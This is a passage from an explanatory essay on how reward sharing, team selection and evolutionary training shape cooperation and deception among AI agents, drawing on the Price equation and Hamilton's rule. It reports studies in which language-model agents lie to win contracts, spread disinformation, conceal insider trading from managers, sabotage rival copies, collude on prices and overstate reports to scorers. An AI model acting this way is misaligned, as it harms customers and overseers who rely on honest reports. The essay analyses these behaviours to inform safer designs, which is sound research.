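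It is also unclear how many of the extra wins came from lying. When the prompt did not mention deception, bidders made a false claim in 88% of sessions before the update and 94% after it, but wins rose about sixfold. The two bidders' published win rates before the update add up to at most 16%, so most sessions seem to have had no winner, even though the client was supposed to choose one of them. Part of the improvement may simply be that bidders learned to make an acceptable offer.

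On the honesty-guided path, Gemini won every contract and lied in fewer turns, but it made more than five false claims per session, compared with 3.7 on the neutral path. Ying and colleagues interpret this as greater rhetorical effort. Their measure counts false claims, though, so these agents told more lies in fewer turns. Instructing the agents to be honest did not stop them from lying when they were rewarded only for winning.

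Deceptive strategies did transfer better. When the researchers tried strategies developed in one scenario in nine others, deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all nine, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. Without the update, the models had won between 11% and 22%. The deception-guided agents were also worse at recognising their own lies. Gemini acknowledged 67% of them and Qwen 70%, while agents on the other two paths acknowledged all of theirs. A designer who relies on agents to report their own deception could therefore miss more of it when the agents are encouraged to deceive.

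### Traits that nobody pays for

Pilgrim and colleagues removed reflection. Their populations contained 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how they were rewarded.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, it paid 1 unit for each token it wrote, and mistakes cost nothing. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral control, the program randomly chose both the two agents to remove each round and the parents of the new ones.

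| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At the start, the average agent lost slightly over 200 units per round in either market, so both put similar pressure on the population, though in different directions. Under the token charge, prompts evolved that told the agent to be a "silent calculator" or to show no reasoning. Short answers reduced the charge, but a model makes more mistakes when it writes out fewer steps.

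The neutral control tests whether rewriting prompts changes behavior without selection, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out. Accuracy rose in the control, although with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Rewriting may therefore raise accuracy by itself, in which case selection under the token charge had to overcome that effect. In the market with fines, rewriting may explain part of the improvement, but final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the control.

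Biologists call characteristics such as accuracy and answer length correlated traits: selection on one also changes the other. The Price equation shows why. Let x be the number of tokens an agent writes and h a trait that has no effect on its payment. If fitness falls by k for each token, the selection term for h is

Cov(w, h) = −k Cov(x, h)

This is zero only if x and h are uncorrelated. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was about as strong in the neutral control as in the two markets, so it comes from the model rather than the payment rule. To the extent that agents inherit both traits, lowering tokens by one standard deviation should lower accuracy by about 0.82 standard deviations.

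Honesty can be an unpriced trait in the same way. Suppose h is 1 for an agent that warns its teammates when it is unsure, and 0 for one that doesn't. If the warning takes 30 tokens, it costs 30 units at the prices in this experiment, almost a third of the fee for an answer. Selection for cheap answers would then remove the warnings, and agents would conceal their uncertainty without intending to, even if nobody rewarded them for misleading their teams.

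A designer could pay m for each warning. The selection term becomes

Cov(w, h) = m Var(h) − k Cov(x, h)

which is positive if m exceeds k times the number of extra tokens that honest agents write. Here the payment must exceed 30 units. But it must go only to useful warnings, because otherwise selection will favour agents that attach an empty warning to everything, like the fake signs of cooperation discussed earlier.

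The correlation could also favour honesty. An agent that admits it doesn't know may write less than one that invents an answer, and a penalty per token would then select for candour. A designer cannot tell from the reward rule alone which of these will happen, and has to measure the correlation in the model being trained.

A designer also cannot reward or penalize every trait. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves that when contracts cannot distinguish all the relevant future circumstances, no common set of rules can eliminate the resulting loss of welfare. The paper therefore turns to prosocial agents, which give some weight to others' welfare, much as reward sharing does above the threshold derived earlier.

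Copying whole prompts adds another risk. In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, the final population descended from a single founder. Anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread along with the instruction to be brief.

### Weights trained to win an audience

Correlated traits can also change when training adjusts a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each message, twenty simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the version most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The readers saw only the messages, so a false claim could win if it sounded attractive.

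GPT-4o then compared new messages with the original information. The table shows the percentage of sales pitches that misrepresented the product and the percentage of the other messages that contained disinformation.

| Messages | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred versions | Trained on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
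| Election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Election messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. But most of the absolute changes were small. The paper's abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

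The largest increase is harder to explain by selection alone. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of a rare trait, because each chosen message counts twice and each rejected one not at all. With the simpler method, Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media rose by a factor of 2.4. Either training added something beyond what the readers selected, or the excess is due to chance, which is possible because 1.66% of the 1,024 test posts is only 17. The limit does not apply to the second method, because it also trained on the comments.

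Llama's social media posts are the exception to the pattern. After training with either method, the model won slightly over 52% of comparisons with its earlier version, while its disinformation fell by as much as 29%. The readers and the task were the same as for Qwen, so the relation between false claims and popularity seems to depend on the model. The results for sales pitches also suggest this. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half with the simpler method, although its pitches became hardly more popular. Llama's popularity rose by about six percentage points, while its misrepresentation rose only slightly.

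El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. The preference for the trained model's pitches was therefore not just a quirk of the simulation, but the test did not measure whether people were choosing the false claims or simply better writing.

In this training, one message could succeed only if the other failed, whereas Feng and colleagues' method rewards whole teams of language models. Those teams improved at mathematics and search, but by the argument about correlated traits, this doesn't show whether teammates also became more honest with one another. A team can score better while its members leave out whatever the score does not measure.

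## Can selection on teams produce teams that deceive outsiders?

Reward sharing, clone teams and team selection all favour agents that raise their teammates' scores, and lying to an outsider can raise those scores as effectively as good work. By the definition used so far, an agent that lies to a customer for its team's benefit is cooperating. The main objection to team-level reward is therefore that it replaces conflict within the team with conflict between the team and outsiders, who may be a rival team, a customer or the person who scores the work.

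Hamilton's rule shows how selection on teams can produce teams that deceive outsiders. Suppose a lie lowers the liar's reward by 1, raises its teammates' rewards by 5 in total and harms a customer by 50. The lie doesn't spread among unrelated teammates, because r is zero and the liar only loses, but it does spread among clones, because rb is 5 and c is only 1. The customer's loss doesn't count, since the customer is not part of the population and none of the loss reaches the agents' rewards. A rival team's loss can even help the liar if the program copies only the best teams.

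### Selecting on reports

Suppose an honest team achieves 70 and reports 70, while another team achieves 60 and reports 80. A program that copies teams in proportion to their reports makes 80 copies of the overstating team for every 70 of the honest one. If the two kinds of team start in equal numbers, honest teams fall to 46.7% of the population in one round. The scorer sees only the reports, just as the simulated readers in El and Zou's experiment saw only the finished messages.

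Now let the scorer audit each report with probability p and subtract a penalty F from any team it catches. The overstating team's expected score is 80 − pF, which is below 70 only if

pF > 10

This condition is enough to make selection between these two teams favour honesty, but not enough to stop a team that learns from its own rewards from lying. The overstating team would score 60 if it reported honestly, so it gains from lying as long as pF is below 20. When pF is between 10 and 20, selection favours the honest team, but the overstating team still learns to lie.

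The form of the penalty also matters. With an audit chance of 10%, a fixed penalty of 250 points deters overstatements of up to 25 points but not of 30. To deter overstatements of any size, the penalty has to be more than ten points for each false point. But in evolutionary training a team can't leave fewer than zero copies, so the overstating team can lose at most the 80 points it reported. The scorer then has to audit more than 12.5% of reports for selection to favour the honest team, and more than 25% for the overstating team to do better by reporting honestly.

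Ranking weakens audits further. If the program keeps only the higher-scoring of the two teams, the overstating team survives every round in which it isn't audited. Any penalty above 10 makes it lose when it is caught, so a larger penalty has no further effect. The honest team wins more often than the overstating team only if the scorer audits more than half the reports.

### Shared penalties and rewards for disclosure

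Many false reports begin as mistakes. In a hypothetical case, the overstating team has ten members who each receive the team's final score, and one of them finds the fault after the team submits the report. The chance of an audit is 10%, and the penalty is 100.

| Scorer's response to disclosure | Each member's reward for silence | Each member's reward after disclosure | Extra reward the discloser needs |
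|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the full penalty | 70 | −40 | More than 110 |
| Waives the penalty | 70 | 60 | More than 10 |

A shared penalty gives every member a reason to keep quiet about the fault, including those who had no part in it. If disclosure brings the full penalty, the gap between silence and disclosure is 20 + (1 − p)F. Raising the penalty makes teams more careful before they report, but it also widens this gap once a false report exists.

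Waiving the penalty and paying the discloser separately can reverse the incentive. The payment has to go to the individual, because if all ten members share it equally, the discloser gets only a tenth and the total must exceed 100. Relatedness has a similar effect. Disclosure costs the nine teammates 90 between them, so by Hamilton's rule the reward D must satisfy

D > 10 + 90r

An individual reward just above 10 is enough to get unrelated teammates to expose the team, but for clones under evolutionary selection the reward must exceed 100. Relatedness discourages agents from deceiving their teammates, but it also makes them less willing to expose the team. Gradient learners that share a network have a relatedness (r) of zero under the ordinary update, so a reward just above 10 would work for them too.

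The reward needed to encourage disclosure also shrinks as disclosure becomes more common. If each of the nine teammates has a 10% chance of disclosing anyway, the secret stays hidden only 39% of the time, and a reward of 4 is enough to make an agent disclose first.

But an agent could plant a fault to report it. With the penalty waived, the team would still get its honest score of 60, and the agent would collect the reward. The scorer therefore needs records that show who caused a fault, and should reward a report only if the reporter did not cause the fault. Unrelated agents then have little reason to plant faults for one another to report, but a clone could plant one for its copy to report and collect the reward.

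Disclosure also has to reach the scorer. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical guidelines. In the consulting tasks, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but teammates working on narrow subtasks ignored these concerns and left them out of later emails. A reward for warning teammates would have changed little here, because the warnings never reached the final proposal.

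### Teams that already deceive without training

When Shen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 on consulting tasks, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in consulting and in a task about treating sepsis, but not in one about recommending news.

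*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured deception of an outsider more directly. An agent managing a simulated portfolio received a tip about a secret merger, decided whether to trade, and reported its reasons to a manager. In the team version, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision. No prompt included an instruction to use the tip or hide it.

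| Percentage of all runs, average of seven models | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded on it, concealed this in the report and kept denying it when asked | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Onyame and colleagues conclude that working in teams amplifies deception, but most of the increase comes from teams trading on the tip more often. After trading on it, single agents kept up the deception in 88% of cases and teams in 91%.

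Nobody trained or selected these teams for profit, so neither experiment tests whether team selection produces deception. They do show that the teams already deceive often enough for selection to act on it. Onyame and colleagues also found that training on general examples of honesty reduced the teams' rate of sustained deception from 62% to 30%, but did not test whether the improvement would survive later training on team profit. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes similar behaviour outside the laboratory, including a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company.

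### Cooperation within groups and hostility between them

When the outsider is another team, cooperation and hostility can evolve together. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 people. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either hostile to other groups ("parochial") or tolerant. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for their group to share, and tolerant people gained from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups. Only parochial altruists fought. In a war, 14% of these fighters died, but the winners' children replaced the dead on both sides.

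The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruistic and about 15% were parochial; in the warlike state, both figures were about 85%. Neither trait could spread without the other, because altruists who weren't hostile to outsiders had no wars to win, and hostile people who would not fight lost the benefits of peaceful contact and gained nothing in return.

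Selecting teams need not make them hostile. Choi and Bowles kept group sizes fixed except after wars, so a generous group could not grow by being more productive. A training program that copies productive teams gives cooperation another way to spread. Their result is more relevant when a program ranks teams and lets them interfere with each other, because teams can then advance only at one another's expense. Scoring teams against a fixed standard, or keeping them apart during the task, removes the reward for sabotage.

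Experiments on people confirm that competition between groups can increase cooperation inside them. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016), 168 students played a public goods game in groups of four. In some sessions, the experimenters announced that the lowest-earning third of groups would not play the second half. In others, they eliminated the lowest-earning third of individuals, or only told groups how they ranked.

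| Rule announced for the first half | Contributions in the first half | Contributions in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 35% | 25% |
| Eliminate individuals | 36% | 23% |
| Rank groups only | 42% | 35% |
| Eliminate groups | 92% | 62% |

The 92% came before any group had left, so the students were responding to the threat, not to past selection. Once the threat was gone, contributions fell steadily. The students also had no way to harm another group or misreport what they had contributed. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of group competition in a setting where groups could not deceive or harm outsiders, which is the behaviour this objection is about.

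Copies of the same model can fight if they have incompatible goals, so using one model for every team doesn't prevent conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model worked on the same program, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different language. They locked one another out and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

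### Sellers who cooperate against their customers

Sellers that collude to keep prices high cooperate with one another at their customers' expense. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with language models that repeatedly set prices for competing products. "Patient" sellers were told to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
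|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Mixing models therefore does not reliably protect customers.

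Details of the setup can matter just as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every period using an unsummarised record of recent periods, including their rivals' prices. Copies of the same agent competed prices down when they instead updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods using a summary of past results. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators need to examine how a company deploys an agent as well as the agent's model and prompt.

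Removing private communication may not help either. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, groups of three to eight agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Each seller in these experiments was pursuing its own profit. They colluded because the game was repeated, so undercutting a rival today could start a price war tomorrow. Sharing rewards among sellers would raise prices even in a single round. Suppose each of two sellers sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price) units, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Their best prices at three levels of reward sharing are:

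| Reward sharing (s) | Weight on the other's profit | Price | Units each sells | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.3 |

At full sharing, the two sellers charge the monopoly price without exchanging a message. A team reward based on profit directly trains the sellers to do this, so a designer who wants to protect customers has to include their losses in the score or keep competing sellers on separate teams.

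### Better checks and better lies

A customer or scorer can respond by rewarding only teams that seem honest, but this selects for seeming honest as well as for being honest. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models the problem with three types of individual. Conditional cooperators help only partners they believe to be cooperative. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, which lowers their payoff by d.

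In one of their examples, helping lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the receiver's by 1.5, and cooperators mistakenly help 20% of known defectors. A cooperator among cooperators earns 1.0 per round. If concealment lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1, the deceiver earns more than 1.0 when its deception succeeds over two-thirds of the time. Deceivers then replace the cooperators, but soon have nobody left to exploit. Honest defectors, who avoid the 0.1 loss from concealment, then replace the deceivers, and cooperation disappears.

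The outcome changes if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. Deceivers and cooperators can then coexist indefinitely, much as misleading signals persisted among robots that learned to follow them less. This suggests that a scorer can limit deception, without eliminating it, by adapting its audits to new forms. It also suggests continuing to check for deception once honesty is common, when an auditor might otherwise stop.

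McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species. Species with more kinds of cooperation, such as sharing food and forming coalitions, had more recorded cases of deception, even after the researchers allowed for brain size and how much scientists had studied each species. Most of these reports were anecdotes, and the researchers call the result initial support, not an authoritative test. Both the model and the comparison concern individuals, so they show how a scorer's checks can select for deception, but not whether teams are better at deceiving.

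### Would training in groups select for honesty?

In the comments on the forum post *eight claims about multi agent agi safety*, two readers disagreed about whether multi-agent training would favour honesty. One argued that human honesty, like human deception, evolved among interacting people, so multi-agent training might also contain group selection for honesty. The other replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited when their members could make reliable commitments or when lying put the liar at a disadvantage. An AI system that learns against a nearly fixed set of humans faces no such pressure, so this commenter expected deception to outperform honesty there. The commenter thought the same would probably happen among AI systems, because ordinary training contains no group selection.

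The experiments on signalling robots support parts of both positions, since misleading signals evolved only when unrelated robots competed individually. Multi-agent training can therefore use group selection to favour honesty, but the designer has to build that selection in.

The first commenter then asked whether AI systems that evolved to be honest would be honest only with one another. Nothing in the Price equation extends their honesty to humans. The robots' signals improved because the program counted their teammates' food towards each robot's fitness. Selection would favour honesty towards a human outside the team only if misleading that person lowered the team's score, and in the audit example the team could raise its score by misleading the scorer. An agent might still carry a general habit of honesty from its team to outsiders, as the effects of honesty training in Onyame and colleagues'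 experiment carried over to a trading task that the training had not included. But further selection on the team's reports would gradually weaken that habit wherever lying to outsiders raised the team's score.

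## Does the theory predict results or only describe them?

No experiment described so far could have contradicted the Price equation. If Muir's hens had become more violent under group selection, the equation's terms would have had different values but would still have added up to the observed change. Critics conclude that the equation only restates results. They also dispute what its between-team term measures and whether Hamilton's rule holds when benefits depend on what others do.

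### An identity and a forecast

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has been the Price equation's most persistent critic. According to Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, van Veelen and three colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's secret of success, which was to score one more goal than the opponent. *Price's equation made clear* replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly this, because it defines the aim of the game. The equation similarly defines selection, and we should not expect a definition to predict anything. Frank notes that he himself called the equation a "mathematical tautology" in 1995. He values it, like other mathematical identities, because writing something in a new way can reveal connections.

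Price had doubts too. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* cites a 1973 letter in which he told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. For example, a between-team term of 0.36 can come from a slope of 4 and a variance of 0.09, as in teams A and B, or from a slope of 9 and a variance of 0.04. A designer who knows only the 0.36 can't tell whether the teams are well sorted, as in the first case, or cooperation is very productive, as in the second.

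In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if one first assumes a causal model. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the multilevel version to companies that employ AI agents, and chose it because it assumes no causes. That makes it suitable for describing past change, but a manager who wants to predict a new rule's effects needs a model of how the rule affects behaviour.

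Because the equation covers one round of copying at a time, two populations that start with the same share of cooperators and the same R can end up very different. Suppose two large populations play the game of teams A and B in teams of ten. In the first, half the teams have eight cooperators and half have two. In the second, 18% of teams have ten cooperators, 18% have none, and 64% have five. Both populations start with 50% cooperators and an R of 0.36. The descendants of each team stay together, and all copies are exact.

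| Share of cooperators | Teams of 8 and 2 | Teams of 10, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| After 2 rounds | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| After 5 rounds | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Eventually | 0% | 100% |

The outcomes differ because later variances depend on finer details of how the teams are composed, which the Price equation does not track. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* says the geneticist Richard Lewontin was apparently the first to notice this problem, which biologists call dynamic insufficiency. Frank replies that the problem as stated leaves out the necessary information, so any other method would need it too. The Price equation forecasts as far ahead as ordinary population genetics if it starts from the same assumptions.

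Forecasts therefore come from the added model. The breeders, for instance, made theirs by assuming that each bird has fixed heritable effects on itself and its cage mates. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (Cooney, 2022) describes a model that specifies enough to run indefinitely. It has infinitely many groups, whose members play prisoner's dilemmas. Individuals reproduce according to their own payoffs, and whole groups reproduce according to their average payoff. In this model, cooperation survives in the long run only if competition between groups is strong enough relative to competition within them.

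The model also makes a less obvious prediction, that even strong competition between groups can fail to produce the best mix of cooperators and defectors. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. The best group then has two-thirds cooperators and an average payoff of 3.67, compared with 3 for a group of cooperators only. But the long-run average never exceeds 3, however strongly groups compete, because defectors go on multiplying in any group that has the best mix. Cooney calls this the "shadow of lower-level selection". Of the four remedies he studied, only making individuals care about their partners' payoffs as much as their own removed it. For a pair, this is the same as full reward sharing.

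### A between-team term without a team effect

Suppose eight of the ten agents in one team and two of the ten in another have the private skill described earlier, which adds 1 to its owner's fitness only. The first team has a higher average fitness only because more of its agents have the skill. The between-team term in the Price equation is 1 × 0.09 and the within-team term is 1 × 0.16, so 0.09 of the total of 0.25 counts as selection between teams, even though no agent gains anything from its teammates.

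Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth introduced to evolutionary biology in 1987, was designed to separate such cases. It fits a regression of fitness on the agent's own trait, z, and its team's average, Z:

w = constant + β₁z + β₂Z

The agent's own trait contributes β₁Var(z) to the change, and its team contributes β₂Cov(Z, z). The covariance equals the variance between teams, 0.09. The method is close to the regression behind Hamilton's rule, except that it counts the agent as part of its own team. The table compares the two methods for teams with eight and two carriers.

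| Trait and selection | Price: between teams | Price: within teams | Contextual: team | Contextual: own trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all agents compared | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.45 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Private skill, all agents compared | +0.09 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Private skill, equal copies for each team | 0 | +0.16 | −0.09 | +0.25 | +0.16 |

In the second row, contextual analysis correctly finds no team effect. The 0.09 is also correct. It is the selection term the private skill would have if the program gave all members of a team the same fitness. The skill would still spread in that case. A designer needs the Price terms to learn what copying whole teams would do, and the regression to learn whether agents benefit from having carriers as teammates.

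Contextual analysis goes wrong in the third row. Here the program allows each team the same number of copies, which biologists call soft selection, so there is no selection between teams. But an agent leaves fewer copies if its teammates are skilled, since they compete with it for the team's fixed quota. This appears in the regression as a team effect of −0.09.

The regression has practical limits too. If every team consists of clones, z and Z are always equal, so no data can separate their effects. If the first team also worked in an easier arena that gave each member an extra 0.6, the regression would return a β₂ of 1, making it look as though carriers had helped their teammates.

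*Price's equation made clear* objects more basically that contextual analysis keeps the individual as the thing selected and so does not measure group selection in the traditional sense. Frank disagrees with the philosopher Samir Okasha, who had presented contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank's reason is that contextual analysis simply replaces fitness, w, in the equation with a regression, which is also why the totals in the table agree.

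### When benefits do not add up

Hamilton's rule works with a fixed b and c if each act of help has the same effects whatever others do. The test with food-sharing robots met this condition, but a task that needs both halves of a password does not. Suppose two agents each hold one half. Revealing a half lowers an agent's fitness by 1, and if both reveal, each gains 3. This is a threshold game, in which no one benefits until enough agents contribute.

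With c = 1, b = 3 and a relatedness of 0.25, rb is 0.75, so Hamilton's rule with fixed values predicts that revealing always declines. But when a share p of the population reveals, a revealer's partner also reveals with probability r + (1 − r)p. Revealing therefore spreads if

3 × (0.25 + 0.75p) > 1

which is true once more than one agent in nine reveals. The rule with fixed values is right while revealers are rare and wrong after that.

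The general version of Hamilton's rule avoids the error by recalculating b and c as regression slopes for the population as it currently is. For the password game, with r still 0.25, this gives:

| Share of agents that reveal | b | c | rb | Does revealing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 | No |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 80% | 2.04 | −1.04 | 0.51 | Yes |

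The direction is now always correct. But b more than doubled and c became negative even though the rules of the game never changed. A designer who measured b and c when 10% of agents revealed could not use them to predict what would happen at 50%.

Thresholds can also allow altruism to spread among agents that are only slightly related. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, studied a repeated public goods game in large groups. Altruists contribute in the first round, and after that only if enough of the group contributed in the round before. When a contribution gives the others three times what the giver loses, and altruists require a third of the group to contribute, their equation for weak selection gives these minimum values of relatedness for rare altruists to spread:

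| Rounds per generation | Relatedness needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

With one round, this is Hamilton's rule. With more rounds, the rare groups that happen to contain many related altruists matter most, because they pass the threshold and keep cooperating, while altruists in other groups lose out only once. Average relatedness (r) doesn't show how many such groups there are, so two ways of forming teams could have the same r and produce opposite results.

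### The dispute of 2010

Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson started the best-known argument over the rule with a 2010 article in *Nature*, in which they wrote that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". The following year, more than a hundred biologists signed a reply that called the theory behind the rule "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Further rebuttals followed from both sides, and Birch and Okasha found that some people thought the theory had collapsed while others thought it was stronger than ever.

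Both statements can be true, because "Hamilton's rule" can mean either the version with fixed payoffs or the general one. Nowak and others later objected to the general version too, in a 2017 paper whose title says that it "makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically". The general version covers every case of natural selection, even where r is zero, so *The inclusive fitness controversy* says it is legitimate to ask what, if anything, that version explains.

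van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, offers a way to settle the matter. He shows that one can put any regression of fitness into the Price equation, provided that it includes a constant and a linear term for the agent's own trait. Each choice produces a different rule, and every one of these rules always gives the correct direction of selection. Being always correct is therefore no reason to prefer Hamilton's.

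In the example of the two teams of ten, a rule that leaves out teammates uses only the slope of fitness on an agent's own trait. It predicts that cooperation spreads when this slope is positive.

| Cooperators in A and in B | Slope on own trait only | c and b in Hamilton's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | −1.0 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| 7 and 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| 8 and 2 | +0.8 | 0.5 and 4.5 |

The simpler rule is right every time, but its slope has to be measured again for each grouping. Hamilton's b and c stay the same, so someone who measured them in one grouping could predict the result in the others. In the password game, however, Hamilton's b and c also have to be measured again for each grouping, because the rule leaves out a term for both agents revealing. If that term is included, its coefficient is always 3 and c is always 1. David Queller suggested a rule of this kind in 1985.

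Van Veelen requires that the numbers a rule treats as constants stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. If they vary, he blames a missing term in the regression rather than dynamic insufficiency, which means not knowing who will be grouped with whom next. One of his examples uses artificial data in which fitness rises with the square of a trait and has no linear component, yet a straight-line regression gave a slope of 0.984. The Price equation balanced exactly with this slope in it, so checking the balance would not have revealed that the slope was meaningless.

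He concludes that whether Hamilton's rule holds is not a meaningful empirical question, and that researchers should instead ask what form the fitness function has and use the rule that follows from it. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the work as part of an emerging theory of nonlinear cooperation. The approach is hard to use in practice because the number of possible terms grows quickly with team size, and estimating them all would take a lot of data.

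### Are the two accounts always equivalent?

The group-selection and kin-selection accounts both gave 0.20 for the two-team example. *Price's equation made clear* takes such agreement to be general and calls the long debate between the two accounts "largely over nothing". Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* likewise treats the equation as the common basis of both.

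The usual reference for the general claim is a 1992 paper by Queller. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), van Veelen and colleagues tested its derivation on a simple model and found that the result did not hold, although they accept that extra assumptions can typically repair such results. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* replies that the same model supports Queller when analysed as he intended. In *A simple model of group selection* (2014), van Veelen, Luo and Simon present further models that they say the kin-selection account cannot express.

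Much of this disagreement again depends on whether b and c must stay fixed. The kin-selection account can reproduce any one-step result if they may change with the population, but it works for only some models if they must be constants of the game. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating each agent's fitness directly from the rules of the task, for each possible team, and then applying either account to the results. The calculation for the strict rule in the repeated public goods game used this method.

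### Competition between neighbours

The formulas used so far assume that every team competes with every other. In nature, relatives often live close together and compete for the same space. An animal that helps one relative raise more young may therefore crowd out the young of other relatives nearby. Biologists call this loss of benefit the cancellation effect.

In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Akdeniz and van Veelen show that the effect also applies to competition between groups. Their model arranges groups in a ring. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within each group, but groups with more cooperators are more likely to produce a copy of themselves. Sometimes two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places. In one version of the model, the new group replaces a neighbour of its parent, while in the other it can replace any group in the ring.

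Their two thresholds become easy to compare if we rewrite them with R, the between-team share of variation. For a large number of groups and weak selection, cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k(1 − R) / R when all groups compete

b/c > k(1 − R) / (R − r₁) when only neighbours compete

Here b is the benefit to the group's reproduction, c is the loss to the cooperator's own reproduction, and r₁ is the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. The factor k is the number of individuals replaced one at a time for each one replaced along with its group. With k = 1 and R = 0.36, b/c must exceed 1.8 under global competition. Under local competition, it must exceed 3.6 if r₁ is 0.18 and 7.1 if r₁ is 0.27. The threshold rises with r₁ because a cooperative group gains little from its advantage when the groups it competes with are nearly as cooperative.

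These figures hold R constant. In the full model, local competition also makes group members more alike, which offsets part of the loss, but the local threshold is still always higher when there are more than three groups. With two or three, every group is a neighbour of every other, so the two versions are the same. The difference also disappears when migration is close to zero or so frequent that it mixes the whole population. Akdeniz and van Veelen warn that biologists who measure the variation between groups without finding out which groups compete will overestimate how favourable conditions are for cooperation.

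A training program creates the same problem when it divides its teams into small leagues and gives each league an equal number of places in the next generation. Suppose half the teams in a large population are like team A and half are like team B, and the program selects agents within each league in proportion to their fitness.

| Leagues | Share of cooperators after one round |
|---|---|
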